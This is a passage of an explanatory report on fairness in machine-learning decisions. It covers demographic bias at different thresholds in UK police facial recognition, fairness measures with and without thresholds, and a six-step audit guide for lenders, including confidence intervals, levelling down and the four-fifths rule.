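| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9 there are no false matches for anyone, but the software finds 98% of the Asian volunteers and only 87% of the Black ones. At 0.8 the correct-match rates are within a point of each other, but the false-match rates are far apart. An auditor would call the software fair at 0.9 if they looked only at false matches, or at 0.8 if they looked only at correct matches. Of the five thresholds, 0.85 comes closest to equal rates on both measures.

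Results by ethnic group also hide differences between men and women. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate is 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, Black men have the lowest correct-match rate of any group, 83.0%, compared with 90.1% for Black women, although that difference falls just short of statistical significance. The threshold therefore affects whether the software performs worse for Black women or Black men.

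The laboratory also reported results for four age bands, roughly the quartiles of the volunteers' ages. At a threshold of 0.8, the false-match rate was 3.3% for ages 12–20, 5.2% for 21–29, 2.2% for 30–41 and 0.1% for 42–76. The differences between the three younger bands were not significant. The rate is clearly lower in the oldest band, but four bands are too few to tell whether it drops sharply at about 42 or declines gradually before then.

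Some of these figures rest on very few errors. The false-match rate for white people at 0.8 has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as it would if there had been only one false match. The difference from the other groups is far too large to be chance, but the data can't show precisely how many times higher their rates are. The ratio also changes with the threshold. Black women had about 100 times the false-match rate of white women at 0.8 (9.9% against 0.1%), 12 times at 0.75 and 5 times at 0.7. Over the same thresholds the gap grew from 10 to 35 to 57 percentage points, so lowering the threshold makes the software look fairer by the ratio but less fair by the difference.

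A false match harms the person in the database who resembles the suspect, so the laboratory also counted whose photographs wrongly came up as the top match. With equal numbers of searches for each combination of ethnicity and gender, 20% of these photographs showed Black women and 13% showed white men when there was no threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares were 37% and 4%. The threshold reduced mistakes for everyone, but by very different amounts. Per 100 searches, wrong top matches fell from 20 to about 13 for Black women and from 13 to about 1 for white men.

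The results also depend on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated each group's share of the wrong top matches for searches with the same demographic mix as arrests, about 1% Black women and 69% white men. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the wrong top matches and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the software.

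These rates do not carry over directly to police work. Camera stills are often blurred, which can change the scores, and the laboratory warned that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test database and has a different mix of people. If its mix matches that of arrests, it holds over 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test database (about 13 million), but only about six times as many of Black women (about 190,000). Most false matches come from the same group as the person in the image, so the test may overstate the gap between Black women and white men at a given threshold.

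### Police raise the threshold and lower it again

Police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, a year before the public saw them. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reconstruct what happened from internal documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The findings were that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

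The documents acknowledge that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but say forces found that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, replied that convenience is a weak reason to override fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police time.

The share of searches returning a match fell from 56% to 14%, but it is unclear how much useful information police lost. The missing results include both correct and false matches, and nobody has published the split. A rough check using the laboratory's figures assumes that the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and that real searches behaved like the test. About 35% of the people police searched for would then have to be in the database for 56% of searches to return a match at 0.7. At 0.9, about 32% of searches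 would return a match, well above 14%. Either the original threshold was lower than 0.7, or real images score lower than the test images. If real images score lower, a threshold of 0.9 would discard many correct matches, and the police complaint would have some merit.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the overall correct-match rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, which suggests that the setting is about 0.8 or lower. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the false-match rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

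The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, also learned of the bias late. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The official defence of a low threshold is that officers review every match. The Home Office says police have reissued their training and guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough other checks. In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on a match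 led to inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

Some users also submitted blurred images or images with several faces, which affects the error rates. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, and each extra photograph adds another chance of a false match at the same threshold.

*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports the inspection's finding that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is about 24,000 searches a month, close to the Home Office's figure for the national database, so both figures probably cover much the same system. The 74% share is higher than the 56% before police raised the threshold. A lower threshold could explain this,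 but so could better images or a larger database.

In the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and a database of the same size. Idemia's scores use a different scale, and at any threshold between 3052 and 3981 the algorithm found the right person in every search and made no false matches, so there was no gap in either rate.

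Outside that range, gaps appeared. At a threshold of 2010, 5% of all searches for people not in the database returned a false match, but the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21–29 and 2.8% for those aged 42–76. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian volunteers, 95.2% of white ones and 92.5% of Black ones. It found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women, whereas Cognitec's software at its strictest setting found a smaller share of Black men than of Black women. Police therefore cannot assume that a strict threshold will disadvantage the same people when they change software.

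The new algorithm is clearly better, and police can choose from a range of thresholds at which it made no errors. But a perfect score means the test was too easy to show where the algorithm starts to fail. The test included only 60 Black women, and even if none of them suffers an error, the true share of Black women affected could be as high as 5%. Blurred images may also score lower, which would tempt police to lower the threshold until they get enough leads, possibly taking it below the error-free range.

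The laboratory tested finished products and changed only the threshold. Its results show that changing the threshold can move a gap from one rate to another, but not whether balancing the loss during training would have made the gap smaller or more stable.

### Threshold sweeps from 2026

A threshold sweep measures a model at many thresholds instead of one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* includes a sweep with retraining, in which the paper's method, SAFER, is trained separately for each threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured at that threshold. The fairness measure is the average gap in true positive rates between small subgroups and everyone else, counting only the part that chance cannot explain (the next section covers tests for this). The table shows how far SAFER reduced this measure compared with ordinary training at the same threshold.

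| Decision threshold | Adult: reduction | Adult: accuracy | COMPAS: reduction | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 points | 69.6% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 82.2% | 8.9 points | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 83.9% | 13.1 | 53.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 84.3% | 8.4 | 63.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 81.7% | 7.8 | 51.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 76.2% | 1.1 | 50.2% |

The paper concludes that the benefit persists across the thresholds people would use in practice. On Adult, the measure fell or stayed about the same at every threshold, although the reduction at 0.3 was far smaller than the variation between runs. On the German credit data, there was almost no measurable gap to reduce.

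The COMPAS results support the conclusion less well. In this version of the data, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone is right half the time. If it flags everyone, its true positive rate is 100% in every subgroup, so it has no gap but is useless. The paper discards the lowest thresholds for this reason. But at a threshold of 0.3, SAFER reduced the measure by 8.9 points with an accuracy of 50.0%, so ordinary training still distinguished between defendants at that threshold, while SAFER apparently flagged almost everyone. Accuracy was also within about a point of 50% at thresholds of 0.7 and above. Any model loses accuracy as its threshold moves away from 0.5, but only the models at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 did noticeably better than a constant prediction.

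The paper suggests basing the threshold on the costs of each kind of mistake, on a regulatory rule, or on a preliminary model. Every model in the sweep ran at its own threshold, so the experiment does not measure how much of the gap returns when a lender moves the threshold without retraining.

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, varied only the decision threshold of two face recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, which judged whether two photographs showed the same person. As the threshold rose, the gap in false positive rates approached zero, while the gap in false negative rates (the share of same-person pairs that a model rejects) approached 100 points. The police software showed the same kind of trade-off between 0.8 and 0.9.

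Alsayed's evidence is weak. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, and differences between such groups should be mostly chance. At a high enough threshold, a model rejects every genuine pair in every group, so the gap in false negative rates should return to zero. The published group results are also inconsistent. One group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, which requires an accuracy between 95% and 97%, but the paper reports 90%.

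Alsayed also combines several measures into an index of how much they disagree, and treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement. The printed formula ranks groups by each measure, ignoring that high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad. For the paper's four groups, accuracy and both error rates agree on which group is best and which is worst, yet the formula gives about 0.9.

### Measures that need no threshold

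A lender can avoid choosing a threshold by making the whole distribution of scores the same in each group. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are. For predicted probabilities it is

$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F_A(t) - F_B(t)\big|\, dt,$$

which is the average size of the gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Unlike the difference in means, it does not let positive and negative gaps cancel. The eight applicants have equal mean scores, but after the logistic function turns their scores into probabilities, the distance between the groups is 0.34, an average gap of 34 points.

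When the groups are the same size, the lender can compute the distance by sorting each group's probabilities, pairing the lowest in A with the lowest in B and so on, and averaging the differences. Moving any probability slightly changes the distance, so it has a gradient and training can reduce it without a surrogate for the hard decision. If the distance reaches zero, the selection rates are equal at every threshold. In the skin-tone experiment described earlier, Shilova and colleagues made the score distributions similar across groups, and accuracy fell by about one point.

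Matching the distributions reduces accuracy more when the groups' true repayment rates differ. Suppose 60% of A and 40% of B would repay. If the two groups have identical distributions of predicted probabilities, their average prediction is also the same, say 50%. The model then underestimates repayment in A by 10 points on average and overestimates it in B by 10. To equalise error rates at every threshold instead, the lender has to match the distributions separately among repayers and among non-repayers. If the model predicts better for A than for B, the easiest way to do that may be to make its predictions for A worse.

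The gap at the threshold in use can be large even when the distance is small. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.51 in A and 0.49 in B, the distance is 0.02, but the gap at a threshold of 0.5 is 100 percentage points.

The problem is extreme in face matching, where one search compares an image with a huge number of photographs. If each false match in the laboratory's test involved one wrong photograph, the false-match rate of 5.5% for Black people at a threshold of 0.8 is about one mistake per 3.3 million comparisons, and the 0.04% rate for white people is about one per 450 million. All of these mistakes come from the extreme top of the score scale, so the two groups' score distributions could be almost identical by the Wasserstein distance and one group could still have over 100 times as many false matches.

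Another threshold-free measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the chance that a model gives a random repayer a higher score than a random non-repayer, with ties counting as half. Comparing the AUC between groups shows whether the model ranks people equally well in each. But adding the same number to every score in one group leaves that group's AUC unchanged, even though it can change the decision for everyone in the group.

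Among the eight applicants, the repayers in group A have scores of 1 and 1 and the non-repayers have 1 and −3, which gives an AUC of 0.75. In group B, the repayers have 3 and −1 and the non-repayers have −1 and −1, which also gives 0.75. Although the AUCs are equal, the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are each 50 percentage points higher in A at a threshold of 0.

Comparing people across groups can detect gaps that comparing them within each group misses. A repayer in A always scores above a non-repayer in B, but a repayer in B scores above a non-repayer in A only 75% of the time. This comparison still averages over the whole ranking, so it can miss a gap at a particular threshold. In Surana's test on abusive comments, reweighting improved the ranking but widened the error gap for most identities at a threshold of 0.5.

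An organisation that knows roughly where its threshold will be can measure the gap over that range and report the largest value. A lender that expects to stay between 0.4 and 0.6 could also train with a limit on the gap at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, using a separate multiplier for each limit. This is a weaker requirement than matching the whole distribution of scores, and it covers the thresholds that affect real applicants. The largest of several measured gaps overestimates the true largest gap on average, for the same reason as the largest gap over many age boundaries, so the lender should fix the range in advance and measure the gap on data not used for training.

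## Checking a balanced model before and after release

A lender that has balanced its model still has to check whether the gap is closed for new applicants and whether it stays closed. The audit has five steps before release and a sixth that repeats them afterwards.

### Step 1: count decisions on held-out data

The lender holds out data on some people and does not use it to train the model or choose its thresholds. It then applies the exact rule it plans to use to these people and counts the decisions, because a smooth approximation of a rate can differ from the actual rate.

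Held-out data matter most for large models, because a model that fits its training data perfectly makes no errors there in any group, which hides any gap between groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites a review of fairness methods for computer vision by Zietlow and others, which found that none of the methods used held-out data to determine error rates.

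If the lender uses the held-out data to choose between models, it also needs a second held-out set for the final figure. When it trains ten models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap is on average smaller than the model's true gap.

### Step 2: train the model several times

Neural networks start from random parameters and see the data in a random order, so two runs of the same code can produce different performance gaps between groups. Suppose five runs have gaps of 2, 9, 4, 12 and 3 points on the same test set. The average is 6 points and the standard deviation is 4.3. A lender that ran the code only once could have reported a gap as small as 2 points or as large as 12.

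This spread matters to applicants if the lender retrains the model every month, because they will face the whole range of gaps over time. If the lender keeps one trained model for years, only that model's gap affects them. The spread always matters for comparing methods, because a single run of each cannot show that a method with a gap of 4 points is better than one with a gap of 6.

### Step 3: put an interval on every gap

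Suppose the lender tests 100 people from each group and approves 50% of A and 40% of B. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$(r_A - r_B) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_A(1-r_A)}{n_A} + \frac{r_B(1-r_B)}{n_B}},$$

where $r$ is a group's selection rate and $n$ is its size. The square root is $\sqrt{0.0025 + 0.0024} = 0.07$, so the interval is 10 ± 13.7 points, or about −4 to +24. The data are consistent with a model that slightly favours B and with one that favours A by more than 20 points. With 400 people per group, the interval would be 3 to 17 points. Getting within 5 points either way takes about 750 people per group, and for true positive rates it takes 750 repayers.

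A small measured gap does not prove that the true gap is small. If two groups of 100 people each had a measured rate of 50%, the measured gap would be zero, but the interval would still extend 14 points in either direction. A lender with a tolerance of 5 points should pass the model only if the whole interval lies within that tolerance, which at these rates requires at least 770 people per group.

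**Small groups.** Many audits flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 points, whether the group has 10 members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* replaces the fixed cutoff with a significance test that compares each group's selection rate with everyone else's. If each of four categories (approved or refused, inside or outside the group) has at least 30 people, the test uses an interval much like the one above. Otherwise, it starts by treating every possible split of people among the four categories as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the observed counts, draws many plausible splits, and uses the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. In both cases, it reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

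The method also shows when a group is too small to judge. If a model refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine refusals before the test detects a disadvantage. If the model refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. Simple arithmetic confirms this, since 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance with probability $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%. Ferrara calls the range below such limits the "no-power zone".

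The test was evaluated on 20 random splits of the Adult and COMPAS data, with a new model trained each time. For one small group in COMPAS, a cutoff of 10 points found a violation in about half of the splits, while the test found none in any of them. In Adult, the test detected a gap in a large group that the cutoff missed. The test's consistency on the small group is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a test with too little data to find anything will give the same answer every time. A result of "no violation detected" for a small group therefore leaves it unknown whether there is a violation.

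When groups are very large, a gap can be statistically significant even if few people would care about it, such as a gap of 0.2 points with a million people in each group. Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 groups that have no true gaps, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The auditor should therefore report every group and measure tested, along with the size of each gap.

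**Retrained models.** A confidence interval for the gap between groups describes one fixed model. In *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) simulated a population with no gap between two groups. At each sample size, they trained 1,000 models on separate samples, and some models learned a false pattern that favoured one group. The ordinary interval described each model's own gap well but often missed the population's true gap of zero. Adding test data could make this worse, because the interval narrowed around an accidental gap. They then used held-out outcomes to correct the model's probabilities. In lending, for example, if people who probably belong to group A repay more often than the model predicts, the correction raises group A's average predicted probability of repayment. The corrected intervals contained the true gap more often than the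 ordinary ones in every setting of this simulation.

The remedy works for average probabilities but not for decisions near the threshold. Suppose 8% of group A have a probability within 0.02 of the threshold. Errors of 0.02 can change A's average probability by at most 2 points, but its selection rate by up to 8. Rudoler and colleagues conclude that errors must rarely flip decisions for the usual interval to cover the gap in decisions that the population's true probabilities would produce. They did not check this condition on their real data. On the Adult dataset, they estimated men's advantage among high earners at 12 points in decisions and 7 points in average probabilities, so the gap in average probabilities is not a substitute for the gap in decisions.

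A lender that often retrains its model can measure what share of each group is close to the threshold. If the share is large, the gap between groups may change with every new version.

### Step 4: move each cut

The lender now moves the three cuts and recounts, without retraining.

- **Decision threshold:** it covers the whole range it might use, since a gap can return when the threshold moves.
- **Group boundary:** for a boundary at age 40, it tries every age from 35 to 45. It also plots the approval rate against age, which would reveal a disadvantaged group on both sides of the line.
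- **Membership threshold:** it compares values from 0.5 to 0.9 with the weighted estimator. If it can get a sample with self-reported groups, it should check the estimates against that too, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

The lender should choose the ranges before it sees any results and publish all of them. Otherwise it could pick the cutoff with the smallest gap, similar to how researchers once picked age 25 because it had the largest gap.

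### Step 5: report each group's rates as well as the gap

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. It can close the gap by approving 60%, 50% or 40% of both groups. An audit that reports only the gap would show zero in all three cases. The lender should therefore publish each group's approval rates before and after the correction.

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that it is common because fairness methods usually select the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing the least certain decisions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. The method therefore approves some borderline applicants in B and refuses some in A. Raising B all the way to A's level would mean approving people who are predicted to default, which would lose more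 accuracy.

With deeper decision trees allowed, the code from the beginner's guide to Fairlearn raised one group's rate and lowered the other's on the Adult data under each of three fairness conditions. Reweighting in AIF360 did the same on the German credit data.

In one hypothetical example, a cancer screening system detects a smaller share of cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The hospital first flags more Black patients for follow-up, until further changes would reduce accuracy too much. It can then close the rest of the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, which does not help any Black patient.

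In computer vision, the review by Zietlow and others found that most methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, found a different pattern when they applied eight fairness methods to 32 tabular tasks, with 20 runs each. The selection rate of the better-off group fell significantly in 52% of the 256 combinations, and that of the worse-off group rose in 64%. The table gives average selection rates for four of the methods.

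| Method | Better-off group | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| Equalised odds after training | 46.5% | 39.2% |
| FairSMOTE (adds artificial examples) | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| Adversarial debiasing (hides the group from a second model) | 46.2% | 35.4% |

The gains and losses do not match, although the study calls this a zero-sum trade-off. FairSMOTE raised the worse-off group's rate by almost twice as much as it lowered the better-off group's. Adversarial debiasing lowered the better-off group's rate by nearly 3 points and raised the other's by less than 1. Part of the worse-off group's gain came from approving more people who should not have qualified, since its false positive rate rose in 61% of combinations.

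Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta adjusts its bids so that the audience for each housing advert is close to the demographic mix of the eligible users. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 pairs of adverts, identical except that Meta's system was active for only one of each pair. In all 18 comparisons by race, the racial mix was off by more than 10% without the system and by less than 10% with it. But with the system, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of a hair product advert that normally reaches mostly Black women. Each advert ran for a day on a $20 budget, so the effect on large campaigns may differ.

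The settlement also measures balance by views rather than people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

Levelling up can close some gaps by helping only the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a certain rate instead of requiring equal rates, so lowering A's rate brings the lender no closer to its target. On Adult, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without changing any decisions for men. This reduced accuracy, and they showed the result only on the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality requirement but adding a floor based on how each group would fare without any fairness rule, which also prevents levelling down.

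Chen and colleagues took MirrorFair, the best of their eight methods, and applied it only to the worse-off group. Compared with applying it to everyone, the better-off group had a higher selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks, the worse-off group did about as well, and accuracy was the same in 28. But the gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. Lowering the worse-off group's threshold until the rates matched reduced the gap more often but made accuracy worse in 24 tasks. Imana and colleagues got a better result in advertising by splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

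Levelling up has limits. A hospital can scan more patients, but an employer with ten vacancies cannot hire an eleventh person. Approving more loans can also hurt borrowers who then default. Lowering a group's threshold usually raises its false positive rate, as in the earlier example with three score bands, so the audit should report that rate as well.

### Choosing a pass mark: the four-fifths rule

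Many practitioners use the four-fifths rule, which sets an 80% floor on the ratio of selection rates, to decide whether a gap is small enough. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US employers and federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years.

A ratio is as uncertain as a difference. In the example with rates of 50% and 40%, the ratio is exactly 80%, so the model passes, but it would have failed if the lender had approved one fewer person in B. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. Even if the true rates were both 50%, a model tested on 100 people per group would fail about one time in ten. If both true rates were 10%, it would fail more than half the time.

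The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98% of group A and 96% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, but B's refusal rate is twice A's. Some researchers turn the rule into a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, as *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* does. A model with selection rates of 2% and 1% passes that version because the difference is only 1 point, but fails the original because the ratio is 0.5.

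Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that researchers took one part of discrimination law, renamed it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular software. A model can pass the metric and still break the law, or fail it and be lawful, because courts also consider business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that the US employment regulator, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

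The rule is also losing its official backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 December that the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding them. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC did not expect the change to affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) warned employers in July that disparate impact liability would remain even without the guidelines.

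An organisation is better off deciding for itself how large a gap to tolerate, based on the harm a gap would do, before it sees the results. It can then check whether the whole uncertainty interval falls within that limit. It can still report the four-fifths ratio for comparison.

### Step 6: repeat the audit after release

A gap can open without any change to the model. Suppose a lender approves 50% of applicants in both group A and group B. Of 200 applicants in B, 100 come from a wealthy area, where it approves 70%, and 100 from a poor area, where it approves 30%. The lender then opens a branch in the poor area, and the number of B applicants from there rises to 300. It now approves 160 of B's 400 applicants, or 40%, which is 10 points below A's unchanged rate.

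The lender should therefore repeat the audit on a regular schedule, because populations drift, and also whenever it retrains the model, moves a threshold, enters a new market or receives an update from a vendor. Meta reports its figures every four months to an outside reviewer, who recalculates them from data that Meta supplies. Imana and colleagues argue that independent test adverts would make the review stronger. They also found that adverts labelled as credit or employment, for which Meta applies the same system voluntarily, still had a racial mismatch above 10%, so a result in one market is weak evidence about another.

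If the lender tests for a gap every month at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the gap never opens, so it should confirm an alarm on the next month's data before changing the model. The lender can check selection rates immediately, but checks that depend on who repaid have to wait months or years.

### Symptoms and checks

The same symptom in an audit can have different causes. The table lists failures seen in studies and deployed systems, with a check for each.

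| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The smooth gap is near zero but the counted gap is large | The surrogate is too gentle, or a few extreme scores dominate it | Compute both gaps on the same people, then cap the extreme scores and recompute the smooth one |
| The gap is small in training and large on new people | The constraint overfitted, or someone chose the thresholds on training data | Choose the thresholds again on held-out data. If the gap stays large on a third set, suspect the model |
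| Reweighting has almost no effect | The model fits its training data perfectly | Look at each group's training loss. If all are near zero, stop training earlier or regularise more |
| One group gets nearly all the weight and the others get worse | The groups' losses are not comparable | Compare error rates with losses, and check whether loss rises with the length of the recording |
| Accuracy falls after training on the "hardest" cases | Many of those cases have wrong labels | Have people check the labels of the cases with the highest weights |
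| The gap changes when the decision threshold moves | Training or post-processing equalised the rates at one threshold only | Keep the model fixed and sweep the threshold |
| The gap appears or vanishes when an age limit moves | The boundary runs through a disadvantaged group | Plot the rate against age |
| Two estimates of a racial gap disagree | Errors in the membership probabilities | Compare both estimates with a sample that has self-reported race |
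| Identical code gives different gaps | The tool randomises decisions, or training varies between runs | Score the same people twice with one saved model. If the decisions match, the variation comes from training |
| The smallest group has the largest gap | Chance | Compute the interval, then collect more data on that group |
| The gap closes but no group does better | Levelling down | Compare each group's rates before and after the correction |
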